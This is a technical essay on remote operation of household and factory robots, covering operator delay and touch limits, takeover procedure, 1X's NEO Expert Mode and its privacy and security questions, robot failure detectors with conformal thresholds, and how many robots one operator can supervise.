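Verbal instructions carry the least detail. An operator can correct a wrong goal by saying "the other drawer", but can't put into words exactly how hard a gripper should squeeze. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 can take step-by-step verbal coaching. In January 2026, 1X announced a model that turns a spoken or typed request into a generated video of the robot doing the task, then turns the video into movements. The company said this works for any prompt, even with objects the robot has never encountered. Smartmania reports that 1X's NEO robot still had trouble pouring and drawing, and that the model needed 12 seconds of computing to plan five seconds of movement. If the robot alternated between planning and moving, it would move for only about 18 seconds in each minute. A spoken correction could therefore take a while to show, and an impatient operator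 might repeat it or give a second, conflicting one.

### Delay, narrow views and missing touch

Delay builds up as the robot's computer compresses the picture, the network carries it, the headset displays it, the operator reacts, and the command travels back. In 1993, Scott MacKenzie and Colin Ware measured how lag affected people moving a cursor to targets on a screen. With a lag of 225 milliseconds, movements took 64% longer and errors more than tripled. Reaching for a mug through a robot is harder than moving a cursor, but the operator has the same problem, because by the time the picture shows the hand at the target, the hand has already gone past it. At its listed walking speed of 1.4 metres a second, NEO covers 42 centimetres during a delay of 0.3 seconds.

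Operators can avoid overshooting by moving a little and waiting, the strategy that Sheridan and Ferrell studied. If a task takes T₀ seconds without delay and needs N separate moves, a delay of D seconds raises the time to roughly

T = T₀ + N·D

If an operator waits after each move to see the result, a 20-second task with 15 moves takes 35 seconds with a one-second delay and 50 seconds with a two-second delay. Ferrell's experiments in the 1960s, with delays of up to about three seconds, showed that people could still do precise work this way. The method fails when things keep changing during the wait, as when a tap is running or a bottle has begun to tip over.

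The distance between the operator and the robot sets a minimum delay. Smartmania reports that 1X's remote staff work in the United States, and 1X plans to sell NEO in other countries from 2027. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal between California and central Europe, some 9,000 kilometres apart, needs at least 90 milliseconds for the round trip. Real cables and equipment add more. 1X could avoid most of this delay by employing operators in Europe.

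Bandwidth, camera placement and field of view all limit what a remote operator can see. Based on the specifications on 1X's product page, the two cameras in NEO's head can together produce nearly 1.6 billion pixels a second. A home upload connection of 20 million bits a second could carry about one bit for every 80 of those pixels, so the system has to compress the video heavily or send less of it. When the robot reaches into the lower rack of a dishwasher, its forearm can hide the plate from the head cameras. Tau's robots also have wrist cameras, which help with this but give the operator several views to watch. Jessie Chen, Ellen Haas and Michael Barnes reviewed earlier experiments in *Human Performance Issues and User Interface Design for Teleoperated Robots* (2007) and concluded that a narrow field of view makes it harder for remote drivers to judge distance and speed and to notice obstacles.

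The best evidence on operating a robot without a sense of touch comes from surgery, where surgeons have long used robots that transmit little or no sensation of force. In 2023, Max Bergholz, Manuel Ferle and Bernhard Weber combined the results of dozens of experiments and found that people used less force, finished sooner and succeeded more often when the controls let them feel contact. The result probably applies to handling wine glasses too, although surgical instruments are far more precise than a household robot's hand. Touch sensors in the fingers help the operator only if the controls pass the signal on, for example as a vibration or a coloured mark in the headset.

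Fortune (2025) reports that NEO did none of the tasks autonomously in a press trial with a Wall Street Journal reporter. With a person directing it, the robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, according to Smartmania. These times measure teleoperation, not the speed of the robot's autonomous policy. They give some idea of how the handicaps of teleoperation add up, but the trial can't show how much of the time was due to delay, poor vision, missing touch or a deliberately slow body.

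### A takeover in a dishwasher

Suppose a humanoid robot is loading plates into a rack under its policy's control. One plate catches on a prong, but the robot keeps pushing. An operator wearing a headset sees this on the video and presses a button to take control.

The first step is to halt the robot, which is more complicated with a humanoid than with a fixed arm. If all the motors switched off, the robot would drop the plate and fall over, so its balance software has to keep running and its fingers have to keep their grip. The arm should stop pushing against the prong. Keeping its last target position may not achieve this, because that position was probably beyond the prong and the arm would keep pushing towards it. The halt has to change the target to the arm's actual position, which relieves the pressure.

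Next, the software has to discard the movements already waiting in the queue. The policy described earlier supplies a second of movement at a time, so up to 50 old targets may remain. Unless the software clears them, the robot will carry them out when the policy resumes, in a scene that the operator has since changed. The policy may also have begun calculating a sequence before the halt and finish it afterwards. The software can keep the robot from acting on that sequence by numbering each period of control and rejecting any sequence that belongs to an earlier one. This matters more when planning is slow, because a plan that took 12 seconds to compute may be based on a picture from before the plate got stuck.

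The operator's controls must then match the robot's posture. With hand controllers, the system usually records where both hands are at the moment of connection and copies only the changes:

x_robot(t) = x_robot(0) + s·[x_hand(t) − x_hand(0)]

The scale s determines how far the robot's hand moves for each centimetre the operator's hand moves. At s = 0.5, the robot moves five centimetres when the operator moves ten, which helps with delicate work. With leader arms, the robot copies absolute joint angles, so a person or motors in the leader arms must first bring them into the robot's posture. If a shoulder joint is 30 degrees out and the arm is 60 centimetres long, the gripper will jump about 31 centimetres on connection. The fingers must match too, because an operator who connects with an open hand may make the robot let go of a plate it is holding.

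The operator can only now correct the problem. An operator who has just been called, unlike one who has been watching, doesn't know how the plate got there and should look around before moving anything, because there may be a glass beneath the plate. An operator can also easily fix the visible problem and leave its cause in place. If the rack is only half pulled out, for example, freeing this plate won't stop the next one from catching on the same prong.

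Before returning control, the operator needs to consider what the policy will do next. The policy may have learned from recordings that all begin with the arm above the worktop. If the operator lets go with the robot's hand deep in the rack, the policy starts from a position that was rare or absent in its training data. A policy that works only from the current image may also choose the wrong next step. If a separate planner keeps a list of steps, somebody has to mark the plate as done, or the robot may try to load it again. Operators can reduce both risks by finishing the current action and moving the arm back to a familiar position before letting go.

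Finally, the operator should stay connected after the handover until the robot has completed at least one useful action, such as grasping the next plate. A robot that moves smoothly at first may still be doing the wrong thing, such as taking the first plate back out of the rack. If it gets stuck in the same way again, repeating the same correction is unlikely to help much. Because the operator has to keep watching, each takeover takes longer than the correction itself, which matters when one person looks after several robots.

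Some developers avoid part of this procedure by starting with the operator in control. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company, says that its factory robot AIR starts every job under a person's direction and typically learns to do it alone within a month. The operator then stays available for situations that are new to the robot. During the first month, the operator can match the controls at the start of a shift, when the robot is holding nothing. Later, the operator may still take over mid-task, while the robot is holding a cable or component.

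### What remote control cannot rescue

A person who takes control of a robot can make different decisions for it but is still limited by what its body can do. In the Robot Olympics, for example, a shirt sleeve was too narrow for the robot's gripper. According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, Bernt Børnich, 1X's founder and chief executive, says that NEO can't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things. Connecting a more skilled operator therefore won't help if a hot pan has to come off the stove at once.

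For other tasks, the robot's body is adequate but the operator's connection to it is too limited. A robot with touch sensors and a fast controller may be able to catch a slipping cup, while an operator on a delayed video link can't. A policy could therefore learn a task that no remote operator can do, which would leave nobody able to take over remotely and finish the task when the policy fails. Developers can find such tasks early by having good operators attempt each chore through the robot. If the operators fail repeatedly, the service needs a different tool, a person on the spot, or a rule that the robot doesn't attempt the chore. An operator may still be able to limit the damage by moving the robot away from broken glass or asking someone at home to pick up the pieces.

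### Expert Mode in NEO homes

1X advertises remote control as a feature of NEO. When the robot doesn't know a chore, its owner can schedule a session with a 1X employee, called an Expert. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) say in *NEO Home Robot*, the company's launch announcement, that the Expert guides NEO through the task while helping it learn. The product page says that an Expert can "remotely supervise its actions", which could mean that the Expert mostly watches. Fortune reports more specifically that an employee in a headset gains access to the robot's body and cameras for complicated chores, including vacuuming and cleaning the bathroom.

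Smartmania has the fullest description of how a session starts. The owner sets the time and then admits the Expert with a spoken command or on a phone. While the Expert is connected, light rings on the robot's head, placed where ears would be, change colour. 1X says more generally on its product page that the rings show the robot's state, such as its battery and attention. A visiting plumber or a grandparent probably won't know what the colour means, and the owner's permission doesn't count as theirs.

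1X advertises Expert Mode as a service by appointment, which protects privacy but is poorly suited to emergencies. If NEO gets stuck behind a door on Tuesday and the next session is on Thursday, Expert Mode won't help until Thursday unless the owner can arrange an earlier session. In Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X*, Børnich describes a quicker arrangement in which a person steps in remotely when the autonomous model fails. He hasn't reconciled the two accounts, but he may have meant failures during a scheduled session or at 1X's own sites. Owners can also control NEO themselves from anywhere with a mobile app and a virtual-reality headset, so a confident owner might free the robot without an Expert.

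1X also promises two limits on what an Expert can see. Owners can mark rooms that the robot must not enter, and software can blur people in the picture. The Robot Report describes the blurring more narrowly, as covering the faces of people with whom the robot interacts. Smartmania points out that letters on a table stay readable when faces are blurred, and that the robot can't clean a bathroom it may not enter. If the software blurs a whole person, the Expert may also be unable to tell whether somebody is holding up a hand to stop the robot or reaching for the same cup.

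Ynetnews' *NEO* says that early buyers have to accept that employees in headsets will be able to look into their homes. Børnich has called this exchange of household data for a better robot a kind of social contract. 1X's published answers to customers, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, say that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO, and that the company neither sells the data nor uses it to build a profile of them. These statements can all be true, since opting out may keep recordings out of training, but an Expert still needs live video to do the chore. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that 1X's staff teleoperate NEO only at the owner's request. Even without an Expert, Smartmania reports, the robot sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers while it works, though the company says that it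 does not store this data there.

How recordings are handled after a session may matter more than the session itself. According to Smartmania, development versions of iRobot's Roomba robot vacuum cleaner photographed the homes of volunteer testers in 2020. Contract workers in Venezuela labelled the pictures to train software, and some of them shared images, including one of a woman on a toilet, in closed social-media groups. The testers had agreed to the collection, and iRobot and the labelling company said that the sharing broke their contracts. Indicator lights and forbidden rooms would not have controlled what people did with the pictures later.

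There is little evidence so far from customers' homes about NEO. 1X (2026) announced on 30 April that its factory in Hayward, California, had begun full production, and that the robots were going to its research laboratory and to employees for testing at home. It gave no success rates, number of Expert sessions or record of accidents. In 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), Børnich wrote that some customers would receive their robots that year and others later. 1X says customers booked its first year's capacity of 10,000 robots in five days, although Smartmania notes that a booking required only a refundable $200 deposit. In the autumn, Market Business News still described the delivery dates as company plans, with no evidence of widespread use in homes. 1X may have delivered some robots without much publicity.

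### The connection as a way into the house

An intruder could attack any route that lets an operator help. NEO has at least three such routes: the Expert's connection, the owner's app, and the software updates through which 1X plans to add abilities. Careful checks on Experts would not stop a thief who can control the robot through the owner's unlocked phone. Giving permission by voice is convenient, but the robot then needs a way to tell the owner from a guest, a child or a voice on the television.

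A hacker would gain more from taking over a home robot than a security camera. NEO has stereo cameras, four microphones, loudspeakers and hands, and can carry 25 kilograms, according to 1X. Jang and colleagues say it will open doors for guests from the first day. A hacker who controlled it could look around a home, speak to the people in it and perhaps unlock the front door for an accomplice. They might also learn from the chore schedule when nobody is home. TechRadar found Reddit users who feared a remotely controlled burglary, and BGR reports the concern that even careful vetting of operators would not stop hackers. Nobody has reported such an attack on NEO in a customer's home, but so few robots have been delivered that this is weak evidence of their security.

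A sound design would require two permissions, one from the company for a named employee and one from the owner for a particular session. The robot should check both, and the owner's permission should expire when the session ends, so that a stolen password doesn't give indefinite access to thousands of homes. Someone at home also needs to be able to end the session without relying on the network or the operator. The robot's indicator light should be difficult for software to override, because a coloured ring gives weak protection if an intruder who controls the robot also controls the ring. In 2013 Matthew Brocker and Stephen Checkoway of Johns Hopkins University showed that software could run the camera in some older Apple laptops while its warning light stayed off.

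The system should also record who connected, who gave permission, when control changed hands and whether anyone saved the video. Owners could use this log to check for unauthorised sessions, and investigators could use it to establish whether the policy or a person was controlling the robot when a window broke. The log would also provide figures for autonomy share and takeovers, which few companies publish. But it is sensitive, because a list of sessions and chores shows a family's habits. The owner should be able to read it without giving every Expert the same access.

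In 2025, Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, had to block unauthorized remote access to its Go1, a four-legged robot. The security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that the robot came with an undocumented remote-access service supplied by another company. Anyone with the right key could reach connected robots, watch through their cameras and control them. Unitree said that hackers had obtained the management key, and that it had changed the key and then shut the service down at the end of March. Because the service ran through a central server, one stolen key could give access to many robots, but Unitree could also cut off that access without waiting for owners to update them.

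## How a robot recognises that it needs help

The operator in the dishwasher example was watching when the plate caught on the prong. An operator busy with other work would learn of the problem only if the robot sent a help request. To send one, the robot usually needs a failure detector, which is software that estimates during a task whether the robot is failing or about to fail. Developers have built detectors that use several kinds of evidence, because robots need help for different reasons.

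### Three reasons to call

Suppose somebody tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot may see both clearly and be able to lift either. More camera images won't settle which one the person meant, but the robot can tell that it needs help because the instruction fits the scene in more than one way. It should then ask which bowl to use, and anyone in the kitchen can answer without taking control of the robot.

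Suppose there is only one bowl, but it is clear glass and the policy's training recordings contained no glass. The instruction is unambiguous and nothing has gone wrong yet, so a detector can find the problem only by comparing the camera images with the training data. Unfamiliarity alone is a weak reason to call for help, since a general-purpose robot is supposed to cope with new objects. For this reason, Gu and colleagues (2025) object in *SAFE* to detectors that treat every departure from the training data as a failure.

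In a third case, the bowl is ordinary, but it has slipped from the gripper and the arm is carrying nothing to the microwave. The instruction is clear and the kitchen looks familiar, but the lack of progress reveals the problem. A detector for this case needs to track progress or learn the signs that usually come before a failure.

### Four kinds of evidence

Disagreement among a policy's sampled actions can be a sign that the robot needs help. Many policies choose their movements partly at random, so software can draw many action sequences at once and compare them. STAC, which Christopher Agia and colleagues published in 2024, does this in every control cycle. Each sequence extends past the robot's next observation, so the batches from the last cycle and this one overlap for a short time. The software measures how far the two batches differ over that overlap, and a large difference suggests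 that the policy's plan is unstable. This comparison is more reliable than measuring the spread within one batch, because a policy may divide evenly between passing a vase on the left and on the right, and both routes may be fine.

STAC's drawback is its computing time. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) drew 256 samples per step and needed 1.45 seconds for each step, which is too slow for a robot that plans twice a second. A variant that needs less computation compares just one sequence from each cycle.

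Disagreement also works much better for some policies than for others. Gu and colleagues measured this with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one, where 50% is chance. On unseen tasks from the same simulated set, STAC reached 85% for π0-FAST, a variant of Physical Intelligence's π0, but only 48% for π0 itself. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) describes failure patterns that would explain the gap. π0-FAST tends to fail by swinging about, which makes its successive plans inconsistent, while π0 tends to repeat the same unsuccessful grasp with successive plans that agree closely.

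Xu and colleagues, most of them at the Toyota Research Institute, designed FAIL-Detect to work without examples of failure, because nobody can list every way a robot might fail. The system can use several scores. The most consistent comes from a network that learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. During a new run, the software passes each observation through the network and measures how far the result is from the centre of that distribution. Observations like those in training land near the centre, whereas unusual ones tend to land further out.

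The team tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and on two real ones, in which a two-armed robot folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures average the best score in each setting, which a developer would not know in advance. The hardware tests were also small, with 50 runs compared with 2,000 in simulation. Each policy had learned a single task, so the results are weak evidence about a robot that does many.

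**Classifiers on the policy's internal activations.** Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Gu and colleagues found that when a VLA is failing, its activations tend to gather in the same region whatever the task. To build a failure detector, SAFE, from this pattern, they ran VLAs on several tasks, labelled each whole run a success or a failure, and recorded the last layer's activations in every cycle. They then trained a small network of one or two layers to turn those activations into a failure score. One version adds up its outputs over the run, and another uses a network with memory. Each adds less than a millisecond to a cycle.

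Gu and colleagues trained SAFE on some tasks and tested it on others. Averaged over the simulated tests, the better version of SAFE scored 78% on unseen tasks, a modest lead over the best alternative, a distance measure on the same activations, which scored 74%. SAFE scored 81% on seen tasks, and its small drop on unseen ones is more encouraging for a general-purpose robot than its lead. The team also tried 13 tasks on a real arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each, and SAFE again scored highest on the three tasks held out of training.

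*Genie Centurion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, describes a vision-language model called Task Sentinel that checks whether the robot has completed its current step, rather than looking for failures. The model receives the current camera image and the instruction, and outputs 1 if the step is complete and 0 if not. To train it, people marked where each step began and ended in recordings. The team labelled frames from the last second of a successful step as complete and all other frames as incomplete. When the model outputs 1, the robot moves on to the next step. If the output is still 0 when a preset time limit expires, the robot stops and waits for an operator.

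Wang and colleagues chose this design because a policy's mistakes change as it improves, while the appearance of a finished step stays the same. They had one person supervise two robots assembling sandwiches. The robots spent about 7% of the recorded frames waiting for the operator to respond when their policy succeeded 40% of the time, and about 4% when it succeeded 80% of the time. The calls were therefore manageable, but these figures don't measure how often the Sentinel was right. A false 0 wastes the operator's time, but a false 1 is worse because the robot moves on to the lettuce without adding the ham, and the operator isn't alerted.

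### Setting the threshold

The Task Sentinel has a time limit, but the other detectors produce a score and need a threshold above which the robot calls for help. Most recent detectors set this threshold from past runs using conformal prediction, a statistical method.

Suppose a developer will accept false alarms on 10% of successful runs and has recorded 99 successful runs for calibration. A single score above the threshold triggers an alarm, so the developer takes the highest score from each run, sorts the 99 scores, and sets the threshold at the 90th smallest.

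To see why, add the next successful run, which makes 100. If it is comparable with the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking (ignoring ties). It exceeds the 90th smallest of the old scores only if it takes one of the places from 91 to 100. The chance of that is 10 in 100, exactly the permitted rate. For n calibration runs and a permitted rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

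k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The extra 1 counts the new run. Without it, a developer might take 90% of 99, round to the 89th score, and get false alarms on 11% of successful runs. The formula also gives the least data that will do. A 10% rate needs at least nine successful runs and a 1% rate needs at least 99.

SAFE and FAIL-Detect let the threshold vary during a run, because a score that is normal while the gripper closes may be unusual while the arm crosses empty space. As with a fixed threshold, the guarantee covers the average false-alarm rate on successful runs comparable with the calibration runs. This average is also taken over possible calibration sets, so thresholds set from one particular set of 99 runs may well give a false-alarm rate of 7% or 13%.

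This calculation uses only successful runs, so it can't guarantee what share of failures the detector will catch. A detector that produced random numbers could be calibrated the same way, and it would flag 10% of successes but also only 10% of failures.

The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change. Xu and colleagues started the folding task with the towel crumpled and a blue spatula beside it, and gave the cleaning robot a green towel after training it with white and grey ones. With thresholds set from ordinary runs, several of the scores flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. The successful runs were often slow or jerky, so the alarms had some basis, but they would have been of little use to an operator. Setting separate thresholds for each new setting can help, but the robot must first succeed there several times. *SAFECAST* (2026) explores training and calibrating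 the detector on deliberately altered conditions as another remedy.

### Asking which bowl

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply conformal prediction to robots that plan from spoken or written instructions. The microwave example comes from this paper. Its method, KnowNo, works with a language model that chooses the robot's next step, while other software controls the robot's movements.

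The language model receives the instruction and a written description of the scene, and lists four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each letter. For calibration, the researchers collected 400 examples and marked the correct letter in each. The score for an example is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct letter, and the conformal formula turns those scores into a threshold, q̂. In use, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂. It carries out the option if only one remains, and asks a person to choose if several do.

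Suppose q̂ is 0.7, and the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the plastic bowl, 0.4 to the metal one and very little to anything else. Both bowls exceed the threshold of 1 − q̂ = 0.3, so the robot asks. If the model had assigned 0.85 to the plastic bowl, the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

The failure detectors SAFE and FAIL-Detect calibrate on successful runs to limit false alarms, whereas KnowNo calibrates on correct answers to limit how often the right option is missing from the set. When the right option is missing, the robot can act on a wrong one without asking a useful question. KnowNo doesn't limit unnecessary questions, so a weaker language model can meet the same target by asking more. In tests of planning for a mobile robot in an office kitchen, the robot asked for help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and would have asked in 86% with OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

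In that kitchen, the target was a correct plan in 85% of cases. The robot chose correctly in 87% and completed the task in 76%. Without help, it would have chosen correctly in 62% and completed the task in 51%. The guarantee assumes that the text describes the scene accurately, that the person answers correctly, and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. The gap between 87% and 76% arose because the robot sometimes couldn't carry out the step. In a longer food-sorting task, the robot asked at least one question in 92% of trials. Being asked that often would probably annoy someone at home, although the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

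Later work lets the robot choose between asking a question and requesting a takeover. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), the robot requests a takeover only when its policy can't produce a movement that fits the task. For placing a cup, the intervention rate was 0.06, compared with 0.10 when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 0.16 when disagreement among several policies triggered requests for help. Each question counts as one step of intervention, on the grounds that answering is easier than controlling the arm.

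### Detectors on unseen tasks

SAFE's training data labels each run as a whole, so the opening seconds of a failed run count as failure even if the robot was doing well at that point. Ma and colleagues tried to correct this with FailureSpot. They first trained a detector on rough labels computed from signs in the policy's movements, such as frozen arms, sharp swings and inconsistent plans. People then marked the moment of failure in the few runs the detector was most uncertain about. The researchers trained the detector on three simulated tasks and tested it on seven new ones.

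For π0, FailureSpot separated failed from successful runs with a ROC-AUC of 82%, compared with 68% for the equivalent version of SAFE. For OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, FailureSpot scored between 50% and 56%, close to chance. SAFE scored about 55% with OpenVLA, although Gu and colleagues had reported 73% for it with the same policy and set of tasks. Gu and colleagues trained on seven tasks and tested on three, while Ma and colleagues trained on three and tested on seven. The number of training tasks may account for much of the difference, so a developer who wants a detector to transfer to new tasks would benefit from collecting runs from many tasks.

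Real-world results are also modest. *RAFAIL* (2026) tracks relationships that matter to the task, such as the one between the gripper and the object. It reached a balanced accuracy of 73.4% on three real tasks, compared with 65.2% for the best alternative.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. Their detector, VLA-TuG, also reads a VLA's activations, but they trained it only on the part of each failed run before the failure. They counted a failure as caught only if the alarm came no later than the failure. The table gives the share of failures caught on unseen tasks, averaged over false-alarm rates from zero to 40%. Alarms unrelated to the outcome would score about 20% at best.

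| Test on unseen tasks | SAFE, version with memory | VLA-TuG |
|---|---|---|
| Long simulated tasks, π0.5 policy | 35% | 48% |
| Long simulated tasks, GR00T policy | 51% | 47% |
| New task, familiar skill | 40% | 40% |
| New combination of familiar elements | 41% | 47% |
| Entirely new skill | 30% | 39% |
| Real robot | 25% | 26% |

VLA-TuG has a clear advantage when the skill is new. On the real robot, however, both detectors were only slightly better than random alarms at giving early warning on new tasks, whereas VLA-TuG scored 48% on familiar ones. The real-robot test covered only eight tasks. Gemini, a language model, labelled the failure times from video, so some of the apparent misses may be labelling errors.

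Podolinsky and colleagues also addressed the missing half of the conformal guarantee. They calibrated on failed runs as well as successful ones and looked for a threshold that met targets for both false alarms and failures caught in time. For 4 to 7 of 14 trained detectors, depending on the target, no threshold met both, and the method reported this instead of supplying one. When it did supply a threshold, both targets were met on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target was met in 40% to 86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for thresholds from the ordinary conformal methods. Fourteen detectors is a small sample, but a warning before deployment that a detector isn't good enough is useful.

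### Why most alarms can be false

A detector's accuracy does not say how many of its alarms are real, because that also depends on how often the robot fails. Take 1,000 runs, of which 50 fail. A detector that catches 80% of failures and falsely flags 10% of successes has these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run fails | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Run succeeds | 95 | 855 | 950 |
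| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are real, or 30%, and the detector misses 10 failures. In symbols, if π is the share of runs that fail, T the share of failures caught and F the share of successes flagged, then

share of alarms that are real = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

This hypothetical detector has a balanced accuracy of 85%, higher than the results for FAIL-Detect and RAFAIL. A detector that caught 76% of failures and raised no alarm on 76% of successes would raise 266 alarms in the same 1,000 runs, and 38 of them would be for actual failures.

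As the policy improves, a smaller proportion of the detector's alarms are real. If the robot failed in only 10 runs out of 1,000, the first detector would raise 107 alarms, of which 8 would be real. A developer therefore has to lower the false-alarm rate as the policy improves. For half the alarms to be real at a failure rate of 5%, a detector that catches 80% of failures could flag only about 4% of successes. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at least 58% to 71% of their detector's alarms are real, depending on the target, but those figures come from policies that fail much more often. At a failure rate of 5%, a detector that flagged 10% of successes would have at most 34% real alarms, even if it caught every failure.

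The length of a run also affects how often false alarms occur. If each run takes two minutes, the original detector raises about three false alarms an hour on one robot. Operators who receive many false alarms may respond to them differently, as the discussion of supervising several robots explains.

### Before or after the glass falls

Many evaluations count an alarm as a correct detection even if it sounds after the failure, such as when a glass has already hit the floor. The ROC-AUC that Gu and colleagues report uses the highest score from the whole run, so an alarm in the last second counts as much as one in the first. They measured detection time separately and found that SAFE could often raise the alarm early. In some of their real examples, though, it raised the alarm only after the object had slipped or the robot had frozen. FAIL-Detect's score likewise jumped when a gripper lost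 hold of a part. Such alarms come too late to prevent the failure, but they can prompt a second attempt or a clean-up.

The useful measure is lead time, which is how long before the failure the alarm sounds. A glass takes about 0.43 seconds to fall from a worktop 90 centimetres high. In simulation, VLA-TuG produced a new score every 0.4 seconds, so a detector running at that rate would get one or two readings between the glass slipping and hitting the floor. To save the glass, it would have to react before the slip, perhaps when the fingers close too high on the stem.

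The lead time needed depends on the response. Software can pause an arm within a fraction of a second, while an operator who has to put on a headset and look around needs many seconds. The robot should therefore pause first and then call the operator, provided that holding still is safe. The Task Sentinel's time limit gives no lead time for accidents of this kind. If the limit is 30 seconds and the robot drops the glass after five, the call comes 25 seconds after the drop.

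Averages can hide late alarms. At FailureSpot's best threshold, the average alarm came before the average start of failure, but an average of five seconds early could come from one alarm 20 seconds early and another 10 seconds late. Podolinsky and colleagues avoided this problem by using a stricter run-by-run count. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which combines feature distance with consistency between successive plans, introduces a measure that weighs accuracy against early detection across all thresholds.

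Very early alarms can also waste an operator's time, because robots sometimes recover without help. Ma and colleagues marked runs in which the policy strayed, corrected itself and finished the task. In those runs, an alarm at the first missed grasp would have called an operator who was not needed.

Detecting a failure early achieves little if nobody knows what to do next. *Body and Soul* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to judge progress on each stage of a task, identifies recovery as the main bottleneck. It cites work by Soddy and colleagues, who predicted one policy's failures early but found that none of four interventions reliably raised its success rate. VLA-TuG tries to aid recovery by predicting the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or a bad placement. In demonstrations, pausing the robot and nudging it towards the target rescued individual attempts, but Podolinsky and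 colleagues did not measure how often this works.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes software that requests help when a person's intervention is likely to be beneficial. The software learns this from records of past interventions and of what the robot achieved alone. In simulations and a user study, it reduced unnecessary alerts and gave novices more support without hindering experts, so the best time to ask for help may depend on who is supervising.

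### Confident errors

Measures of uncertainty can't flag a mistake that the robot makes confidently. Suppose it moves the metal bowl smoothly into the microwave, its sampled movements all agree, and the kitchen looks like the ones in its training data. If the language model gave the metal bowl a probability of 0.95, KnowNo would keep only that option and the robot would not ask for help. Conformal calibration limits how often KnowNo makes such errors in comparable scenes, but it can't identify which particular cases are errors.

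Errors of this general kind are common. *Body and Soul* attributes 24% of the failures it analyses to the robot choosing the wrong target, and another 19% to it losing track of its progress or the order of steps. The robot may have hesitated in some of those runs, but a robot can move just as steadily when it is reaching for the wrong object.

A classifier trained on the policy's activations might catch some confident errors, because it learns from outcomes and does not need the policy to be unsure. But it can catch them only if the activations differ from those of a successful run, and they may not if the policy has mistaken one object for another. A separate vision-language model has a better chance because it can compare the scene with the instruction, but it needs enough information to identify the right object. If the instruction says only "the bowl", a model that checks for a bowl in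 the microwave will report the step complete even if it is the wrong bowl.

The check therefore has to use information that the policy lacks or has ignored. A fixed rule against metal in the microwave would work if the software could recognise metal. A person in the kitchen could also catch the mistake if they saw which bowl the robot had picked up, but a remote operator who was waiting for a help request would miss it.

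## How many robots one person can supervise

An operator who watches one robot all day could often do its chores by hand in less time. Supervision starts to save labour when one person can look after several robots. The number one person can supervise depends mainly on how long each robot works before it needs help and how long the operator takes to help it.

### Neglect time and fan-out

When an operator turns away from a robot, it carries on well for a while, then stops, slows down or wanders off course. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) defines neglect time (NT) as how long the robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get it working again.

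Each robot goes through a cycle of length NT + IT and occupies the operator for IT of it. The number of robots one person can serve is the fan-out:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

A robot that works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so one person can serve ten robots, with nine working while the tenth receives help.

The formula also converts an autonomy share into a number of robots. Remote staff controlled Ultra's packing robot for 3.6% of its shift, which would allow a fan-out of nearly 28. Weave's laundry robot, at 8%, would allow 12 or 13. These estimates are too high because they count only the time a person had control. An operator also has to pick the robot that most needs help, work out what has happened to it, plan a solution and translate the plan into commands. Olsen and Goodrich think that working out what has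 happened probably limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. If an operator spends 30 seconds looking round an unfamiliar kitchen before each one-minute repair, they can supervise seven robots instead of ten.

Software can choose which robot the operator attends to next, but a poor rule makes supervision worse. For example, a rule that always picks the robot making the least progress would keep sending the operator back to one with a broken wheel. Even a good rule can slow the operator down, because they may not know why the software picked that robot.

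Neglect time depends on the operator as well as the robot, because people who distrust a robot step in before it needs them. They are sometimes right to, since a robot can seem to be doing well while it drives quickly into a dead end. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the time a robot can manage alone from the time a person thinks it can. In the paper's experiment, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out.

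Researchers can measure fan-out directly by adding robots until the team's output stops rising, or by giving an operator too many robots and counting how many are working at any moment. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood then rearrange the equation to calculate the operator's effort, which is hard to time because much of it is thinking. Suppose an operator can keep only six of the nine-minute robots going. Each call must then take 9/(6 − 1) = 1.8 minutes of attention, even if the operator touches the controls for only one minute.

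### When calls arrive at random

Fan-out is an upper limit because it assumes that calls never overlap. In practice, two robots may drop things in the same minute, and then nothing may go wrong for the next five minutes. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a more realistic estimate.

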